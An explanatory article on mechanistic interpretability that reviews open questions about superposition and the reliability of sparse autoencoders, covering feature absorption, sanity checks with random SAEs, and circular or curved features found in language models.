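# Limited scientific understanding of superposition and sparse autoencoders

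## What the 2024 paper said it did not understand

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network to break that activity into parts people can understand. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by January 2025 sparse autoencoders and closely related methods had become the field's most popular way of breaking a network into parts without deciding in advance what to look for.

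In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model then in commercial use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported extracting millions of units, including some that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and bugs in code. When the researchers set a unit for sycophantic praise to five times its highest observed value, the model congratulated a user on inventing the saying "Stop and smell the roses".

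The paper's list of limitations ends with a three-sentence paragraph headed "Limited Scientific Understanding". The method rests on the theory that a network represents properties of its input, called features, as directions, and that it represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The team found this theory useful in practice but wrote that "it still isn't that tested". They also thought it quite plausible that features are higher-dimensional shapes, or manifolds, instead of single directions. They added that even if the theory is true, they had a very limited understanding of superposition and its implications.

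A companion paragraph, "Inability to Evaluate", concerns how to measure success. Training a sparse autoencoder minimises a mix of two quantities, the error in rebuilding the network's activity and the amount of unit activity used to rebuild it, which is the sparsity term. This mix is only a proxy for interpretability, which is what the team wanted. Nobody has a true list of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the results against. The team could chart how the training loss fell as they used more computing power, and they had found that low-loss runs tended to give interpretable units, but they could not say how to weigh the two quantities against each other, or how they would know if they had weighed them well. In a failed experiment from the same list, the team tried a different formula for the sparsity term, which improved the proxy measurements but made the units less interpretable,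 and they did not know why.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already met this difficulty in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model. They spent some time looking for a number that would show whether their autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. The difficulty remains, and the version of the 2024 paper that the team posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 keeps both paragraphs.

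### Features, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for the token it is processing. A list of *n* numbers defines a point in *n*-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations in terms of directions and angles.

In layers where the individual numbers in the list are natural units, researchers call them neurons. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

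A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not any single neuron corresponds to it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three ways to make this definition precise. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, only properties that people can understand, would exclude, for example, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has found but no chemist has. They settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still described satisfying formal definitions as elusive.

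The linear representation hypothesis supplies the geometry. Each feature *i* has its own direction *wᵢ*, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

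A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a model uses these overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap, reading the activation along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference. If each feature is rarely active, few are active at the same time, and representing more features may be worth the interference.

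### Two features on one axis

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, works through the smallest case of superposition in full. A network has a single number *h* to store two features, A and B. Each feature is present (1) with the same small probability *p* and otherwise absent (0), independently of the other. The network adds 1 to *h* when A is present and subtracts 1 when B is present.

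The features can be read back with a ReLU, the standard operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(*h*) gives the reading for A and ReLU(−*h*) gives the reading for B.

| Features present | Stored number *h* | Reading for A | Reading for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

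The readout is wrong only in the last row, where the two features cancel and it detects neither. This happens with probability *p*², so if each feature appears on one token in a hundred, the readout fails on one token in ten thousand. It recovers 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 99% in this case.

A linear readout, which can only multiply *h* by a constant and add another constant, cannot do this. To recover A, it would have to return 1 at *h* = +1 and 0 at both *h* = 0 and *h* = −1, and no straight line passes through those three points. The best line has a slope of one half, so it gives a value of roughly minus one half for A when only B is present. It recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor linear fit is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature.

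If the axis represents only A, and B is always read as absent, the expected squared error is *p*, the probability that each feature is present. If A and B share the axis, both readings are wrong whenever both features are present, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². When each feature is present on one token in a hundred, sharing the axis reduces the expected squared error by a factor of fifty.

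Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposed pairs like A and B above. At 90%, they stored all five, in a pentagon.

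Superposition does occur in neural networks, but it may not occur in large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their toy-model results would carry over. Their best argument that superposition occurs in real networks was that the theory predicts polysemantic neurons, and real networks have many of them.

Finding polysemantic neurons is a weaker test for superposition than it sounds, because they have other causes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four features are equally common and mutually exclusive, each is followed by a different token, and a single neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires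 for two, the loss is only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. Shi and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two features that each align with one neuron are rotated together by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles and do not overlap.

"Isn't that tested" seems a fair description of the theory of superposition in 2024. Much of the case for superposition in large models rested on toy networks, a symptom with several possible causes, and sensible-looking results from sparse autoencoders, which presuppose the theory.

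Elhage and colleagues ended their paper with a page of questions, including whether any statistical test can detect superposition, how many features to expect in it, and whether it fades as networks grow. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 open questions from that list and from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count two as answered positively, six as answered negatively, three as needing to be restated before anyone could answer them, and 39 as open or only partly answered.

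### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If the theory holds, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the task is to find that set. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a rather weak method for it. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs partly because of that weakness. A more powerful algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE can extract about as much as one of the network's own layers can. SAEs can also handle very large amounts of data.

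An SAE has one wide hidden layer. Templeton and colleagues call its units "features", and use the same word for what the network represents. Many researchers now call the units "latents" instead, which distinguishes what the SAE has learned from what the network represents. Without separate words, it is hard to ask whether the two are the same.

The encoder comes first. Each latent *i* has a list of encoder weights *eᵢ* and a bias *bᵢ*. It multiplies the activation *x* by the weights entry by entry, adds up the products and the bias, and applies a ReLU:

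fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

If the result is zero, the latent is inactive on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each latent has a decoder direction *dᵢ*, and the reconstruction is a constant vector *c* plus every active latent's direction, scaled by how strongly the latent fires:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

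loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up each latent's activation times the length of its decoder direction. The penalty includes the length because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The constant λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the error, and Templeton and colleagues said they had no principled way to choose it. They used 5, after rescaling the model's activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions.

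This loss can be low even when the SAE misses features that are present, as the one-axis example shows. An SAE with two latents, one pointing each way along the line, reproduces the ReLU readout above, with values slightly reduced by the penalty. When A and B are both present on a token, the activation is zero. The SAE reconstructs it perfectly with no latent active, so the loss on that token is zero even though the SAE has detected neither feature.

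A second discrepancy is shrinkage, in which a latent's activation is lower than the strength of its feature. Suppose that a latent with activation *f* and a decoder direction of length 1 has to rebuild an activation of length *L* lying along that direction. The loss is (*L* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest when *f* = *L* − λ/2. When λ is 5, the latent's activation is therefore 2.5 units too low. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

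*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three were trained on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, which in the largest SAE is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

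Many latents were dead, which the team defined as staying inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest SAE was eight times the size of the middle one but had only a little over four times as many live latents, roughly 12 million compared with 2.7 million.

Even 12 million is probably far too few. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the paper's co-author Chris Olah gave San Francisco as an example. The SAE had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood has at least a hundred or so of these. Olah inferred that at least a hundred times more features remained unseen.

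### What the evidence has to settle

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* left open whether the superposition hypothesis is valid for real language models or merely useful, and noted that if it is merely useful, there may be better ways to decompose networks. A direct test would specify a list of features and an agreed error tolerance, then count how many of those features a decoder can read from one layer. A count above the layer's number of dimensions would support the hypothesis for those features. Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, knew of no such count for any trained network and listed the question as open.

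Olah's 2024 note separates two claims about the shape of features that the 2022 paper had treated as one. The first is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The second is that each feature is a single direction. If only the second is false, Olah argued, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if the first is false, "it's back to the drawing board". An SAE depends on both claims because it can only add up scaled directions, one per latent. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still defines a feature only as a "geometric structure" and does not specify its exact form.

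An SAE's latents may not be the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues were explicitly agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. The steering results in the 2024 paper show that some latents' directions affect what the model writes, but not that the model uses those directions as its units. A direction that blends two features could also have a sensible-looking effect. Shi and colleagues think the latents are not the model's own features in the settings researchers have analysed so far, which leaves open whether better methods could find those features. Checking directly requires a case where the features are already known, and nobody knows them for Claude 3 Sonnet.

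## Experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers can test an SAE against known features in two ways. They can invent the features, generate artificial activations from them and train an SAE on those activations. Or they can take a trained model and test for a property that anyone can check, such as the first letter of a word. In both kinds of experiment, some SAEs have reconstructed activations well and still got the features wrong.

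### How a general latent acquires exceptions

Features can form hierarchies. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is a parent feature and "short" is its child. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that an SAE trained on such a pair can learn a parent latent that does not activate whenever the child is present. They called this effect "feature absorption".

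In their toy model, the parent feature is present alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child on another 5%. The child never appears without the parent. The feature directions, *p* and *c*, are at right angles and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Ignoring other features, the activation is *p* on 20% of inputs, *p* + *c* on 5%, and zero on the rest.

Suppose the SAE has one latent for each feature, with decoder directions *p* and *c*. When both features are present, both latents fire with an activation of 1. The average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

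0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.30

Now suppose the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction, so that its decoder direction becomes *p* + *c*. The parent latent's encoder weights become *p* − *c*, which give 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when both features are present. In the second case only the child's latent fires, but its decoder direction supplies both parts of the activation, so the reconstruction is still perfect. The 2024 paper's loss multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction, which is now √2 for the child's latent:

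0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27

Chanin and colleagues ignore decoder length in their proof, which lowers the penalty to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. With or without decoder length, the SAE scores better by missing the parent on a fifth of its occurrences. The penalty also falls steadily as the child's latent takes on more of the parent's direction, so training can lead the SAE from the right answer to the wrong one.

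The proof compares solutions only along that one path and, as Shi and colleagues point out, does not establish that absorption is the best possible solution. Training runs did end in absorption, though. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly, but when the researchers made one feature the child of another, the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

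Varying the parent's strength slightly from input to input produced partial absorption. With both features at full strength, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it didn't fire at all once the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that had a cap on the number of active latents instead of a sparsity penalty, because using one latent where two would be correct leaves room under the cap for another.

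### A spelling test

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests the activations for one labelled property.

One latent in an early layer seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its firings are correct with how many S-words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts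 with S" to the activation.

The researchers set the "short" latent to zero and measured the gap between the model's raw score for S and the average score of the other letters. The gap shrank by more than 6, which divides the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by about 400. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. Zeroing the "short" latent had no significant effect if they first removed the probe's direction from it. So the model's ability to identify the first letter depended on a latent that anyone reading its top examples would label only as "short".

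They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of the released ones and some they trained on two other small models. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in SAEs with more latents or with fewer of them active at once.

These rates are rough. The metric counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. It therefore misses partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents, and the team thought it probably gave an underestimate. It also relies on three thresholds set by hand, although the team reported that a range of values would work similarly. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated its false-positive rate. The metric stops working around layer 18 of the model's 26, where the information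 about the first letter has already moved to another token. First letters also form an unusually clean hierarchy, so the rate for a concept such as deception could be quite different.

### Splitting without finer features

When researchers make an SAE larger, several narrower latents may replace a single general one, which is called feature splitting. This can be harmless. For example, one of the Gemma SAEs had separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", which are more useful than a single latent for some purposes. But the finer features that a larger SAE finds may not have been in the model all along.

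*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. It considers artificial data with two true features, made up of points scattered evenly in all directions around two centres in a 100-dimensional space. Even the best SAE with two latents had a higher loss than one with 1,000 latents constructed at random. According to Shi and colleagues, this held for every sparsity weight up to about 7, and the comparison assumes unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample cannot explain it. Presumably the extra latents lower the loss by fitting some of the scatter.

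Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The answer is either the first or the second name in the sentence, but their SAEs spread this binary property over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. The SAEs also tended to miss a relevant property if another had a slightly larger magnitude, which the team called occlusion.

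The number of latents is therefore a poor guide to the number of features. Later work by Chanin and others, which Shi and colleagues review, found that SAEs with too few latents make the opposite error by merging correlated features into one latent.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

The toy models above have between two and a dozen features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a ratio of features to dimensions closer to what researchers assume for language models. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input.

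The experiments tested four types of SAE, which differ in how they limit which latents are active. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, is a proposed repair discussed below. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

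When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), even though they captured about 67% of the variance in the activations.

The second test was more realistic, with a few common features and many rare ones. The most common could appear on about one input in 16, and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This bias toward common features is unfortunate for safety work, since the features of most interest may well be rare.

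Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves less room for alternative ways of rebuilding the activations. Its near-perfect score in the first test shows that the right answer could be recovered from the data. The other three SAEs explained a similar share of the variance without finding it. Research on dictionary learning gives reason to expect such failures, because exact recovery is computationally hard in general and, under weak assumptions, the data may not determine a unique answer.

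### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can't count how many features an SAE recovers from real activations because the true features are unknown, so they use indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE needs to learn good directions to pass these tests. They trained three versions of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They froze the decoder at random values in the first version and froze the encoder at random values in the second. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

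The constrained SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. In the paper's headline comparison, they scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Interpretability here means how well one language model can predict a latent's firing from another's description of it. On probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a named concept, the constrained SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72. On editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about, say, Paris without disturbing others, they scored slightly higher, with 0.73 against 0.72.

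The probing and editing figures come from different SAEs, as the averages over three runs for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
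| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

It is fairer to say that the constrained SAEs came close to the trained one than that they matched it, since none did as well on every measure. The frozen decoder that did well on probing was much worse at editing, and its random directions were drawn to have the same covariance as real activations, so they contained some information about the data. Over both models and all layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

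The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting direction. But training can still give a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which is a lot of alignment in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces that component to about 0.31. The scores then fell to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, still not far below the trained SAE's, so the main point still holds.

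Other tests do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Shi and colleagues found that SAEs with a frozen decoder were markedly worse than trained SAEs at controlling the model's answer with a few edits on the sentences about Mary and John. They add that this comparison is informative only at layer 12 of Gemma, because trained and constrained SAEs all scored near 0.5 at the other sites.

Frozen versions of TopK were competitive too, and the paper concludes that TopK's advantage on invented features is an artefact of the simplified setting. That does not follow, because if these scores cannot show whether an SAE has learned real features, they cannot show that TopK has failed to. The paper is more careful in its broader conclusion, which presents the findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The findings do undercut one of the main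 arguments for the 2024 results, which was that the latents looked sensible.

### Proposed repairs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the training objective to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and reconstructs the activation several times, first from a small group of latents, then from larger groups that each include the previous one, up to the full set. If the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is not, the first group has to represent the S in "short" without the "short" latent, so the parent latent has to fire. On a toy model like Chanin's, a standard SAE absorbed the parent feature and the Matryoshka SAE did not. This protection depends on the parent being in an earlier group than the child.

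*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the SAE as it was and added a second penalty, computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each pair of latents with similar decoder directions, it takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and adds the two roots. In a batch of 100 inputs from the example above, with decoder directions scaled to length 1, the parent latent fires on 25 inputs and the child latent on 5 if there is no absorption, so the sum is √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24. With absorption, the parent latent fires on 20 and the child latent on 5 with an activation of √2, so the sum rises to √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63. The method then multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 0 without absorption and 0.5 with it, so the final penalty is zero for the right answer and about 3.8 for the wrong one.

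Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B with five training runs each. The average absorption rate was 0.19 for BatchTopK, 0.066 for BatchTopK with C2R and 0.036 for Matryoshka. They prefer C2R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less faithfully, but the difference was small at this setting. Matryoshka scored 0.960 and C2R 0.963 on how well reconstruction preserved the model's predictions. Their proof that C2R discourages absorption depends on a condition that 88% of the absorbing pairs they checked satisfied. They also warn that C2R may suppress distinct features with similar directions.

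Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs also led on five of the eight SAE tests in SAEBench. They were the only type whose absorption did not get worse as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000.

Absorption thus looks at least partly fixable, but these rates come from the first-letter test and share its limits. Reducing absorption also doesn't guarantee finding the right features. Matryoshka SAEs were one of the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the known features, although the test put them at a slight disadvantage because the invented features had no hierarchy. They also impose a hierarchy whether or not the model has one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) aims to improve the method but acknowledges that its approach does not fully resolve the problems of SAEs.

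### Invented features and a model's own

A language model's features may be nothing like the invented ones in the artificial experiments. Korznikov and colleagues used independent features in random directions, whereas real features are surely correlated. They argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. They also ran the four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, while the other three had high explained variance but recovered the features poorly.

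This supports the general pattern but not the particular percentages. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when the researchers changed only how common the features were, so figures such as 7% or 43% are not estimates for Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE that merges correlated features also disagrees with the invented list, but Shi and colleagues point out that it may still describe the model correctly, because the model itself may merge them.

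Board games offer a middle course, since the network is trained rather than invented and the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and others of networks that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The researchers scored SAEs on whether single latents identified facts about the board (coverage), and on how well high-precision latents together could reconstruct the position. These are the scores for chess:

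| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAEs on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The SAEs had clearly picked up something the network learned, since SAEs on an untrained network of the same design found next to nothing. But they also missed a good deal of information that probes could read. This mixed result seems a better guide to language models than either the near-total failures or the near-perfect recovery on invented data, though a chess position is still far simpler to represent than the contents of ordinary text.

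None of these failures refutes superposition, because an SAE can fail whether or not the network it is trained on uses superposition. In the absorption example, the parent and child directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, and the SAE still fails because of the hierarchy and the sparsity penalty. In the experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, superposition was built in, and three of the four types of SAE missed most of the features.

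## Measurements of trained models where the answer is unknown

Researchers can test the assumptions behind SAEs on ordinary language models, even without a list of the true features. These assumptions are that each feature is a single direction, that an SAE's latents are the units the model uses, and that the model has more features than dimensions.

### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds.

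They used SAEs to search for two-dimensional features. Rebuilding a point on a plane takes two latents unless one latent points straight at it, and the sparsity penalty discourages using two. An SAE should therefore cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents that have similar directions. They grouped the latents of GPT-2 SAEs into 1,000 clusters by direction, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. One cluster showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. SAEs trained on Mistral 7B also gave circles for days and months.

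A circle on a plot might play no part in what the model does, so the researchers set problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also had the circles but failed nearly all the problems. The researchers then moved the representation of, say, Monday to another day's place on the circle, set the rest of the activation to its average, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day.

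The paper first appeared as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the discussion it started helped separate the two claims in Olah's 2024 note. A circular feature lies in a plane, and its contribution can still add to the rest of the activation. Features can therefore combine by addition even if some need more than one direction.

A circle also suggests a continuous scale, with Monday night somewhere between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues saw a hint of this: "very late" on a given day landed slightly nearer to the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) found a similar but small shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed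 the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by more than an hour.

When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Colours or temperatures, which vary continuously, might behave differently. They cite a 2026 study by Feucht and others, which found that a model can contain a circle without using it for the calculation. The patching results show that later layers can read the day from the circle, but not that they add days by moving around it.

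### Seven features or one

If the days of the week are seven separate states, they may be seven ordinary features whose directions happen to form a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how this could happen in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They turned passages of Wikipedia into lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each, then trained a small network to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. The features are known because they are the words themselves.

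In the toy models of 2022, features were mostly independent, and overlap between them made reconstruction worse. Words are correlated, so overlap can help. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the directions for the twelve months ended up in calendar order around a circle, although each month was a separate yes-or-no feature. A linear readout recovered 98% of their variance.

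This arrangement also works with smaller weights. To keep 10,000 features distinct and filter out the interference with a ReLU, the network's squared weights must sum to about 10,000. If the network relies on correlations instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions, here 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the correlated arrangement.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape follows patterns of co-occurrence in the data. As a contrasting case, they trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities, using data with no correlations between cities, and it still learned a map. Accuracy was 98% for the full network, 93% with only the two map coordinates kept, and 22% with them removed, so this network computes with those coordinates.

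The circles that language models form for days and months are harder to classify. Calendar words co-occur, which could produce a circle even if each month is a separate feature, but the models also seem to use the circles, so each circle may be a single feature. Both accounts could be true. This matters for judging an SAE, because one that learns twelve latents for the twelve months would be right if the months are separate features, but would have split a single feature into twelve fragments if the circle is one feature.

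### Counting characters

The clearest case of a curved feature comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, because researchers worked out what the curve is for. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break, but its input is tokens, which do not directly give the line's length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the model keeps a count of the characters since the last line break.

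Researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Deleting those six dimensions from an early layer hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations in those dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

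A single direction would be a poor way to represent the count. The activations for the highest of the 150 counts would have to be enormous to keep all the counts distinguishable. The model also has to compare the count with the line width, which it does with attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Some heads rotate the curve of counts, which would be impossible in one dimension. The rotation lines up each count with a slightly larger line width, so a close match means that the line is nearly full.

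A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a successful linear probe is poor evidence that a feature is a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with the help of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. Ten of its units responded to the character count, each over a limited range such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two were active at once. Together the ten units reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks, but they split one quantity into ten pieces, a drawback the team calls a "complexity tax". The researchers could find the simpler description as a curve because they could guess the quantity and measure it, which would be difficult for a vaguer concept.

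### How curves use up latents

A circle of radius 1 shows why an SAE might split a curve so finely. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. The average sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ, is then 4/π, or about 1.27. With more latents, spaced evenly, each point can be rebuilt from its two nearest:

| Latents on the circle | Average sparsity penalty |
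|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, but the penalty keeps falling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a more general version for an idealised encoder, showing that under this type of penalty, adding a direction can lower the loss even when the existing ones already suffice. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, but a tight cap on active latents also causes splitting. If only one latent can fire at a time, getting within 10% of every point on the circle takes at least 32 latents, and getting within 5% takes at least 63.

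In an SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents that responded to the names of months. They proposed an SAE whose units are small groups of directions. In GPT-2, it reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat worse.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this splitting in five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as temperature, colour and years, they counted how many latents it took to rebuild each concept's curve or surface. The tidiest solution would use as many latents as the dimensions the shape occupies. On average, the SAEs needed many more, and their latents were partly redundant. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that indicated the decade. Someone who read these latents one by one could easily miss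 that they describe a single quantity.

Identifying which latents belong together is also hard. Bhalla and colleagues found that, for three known concepts, similarity of direction, which the 2024 search for circles relied on, did not separate the groups. Statistics on which latents fire together did better.

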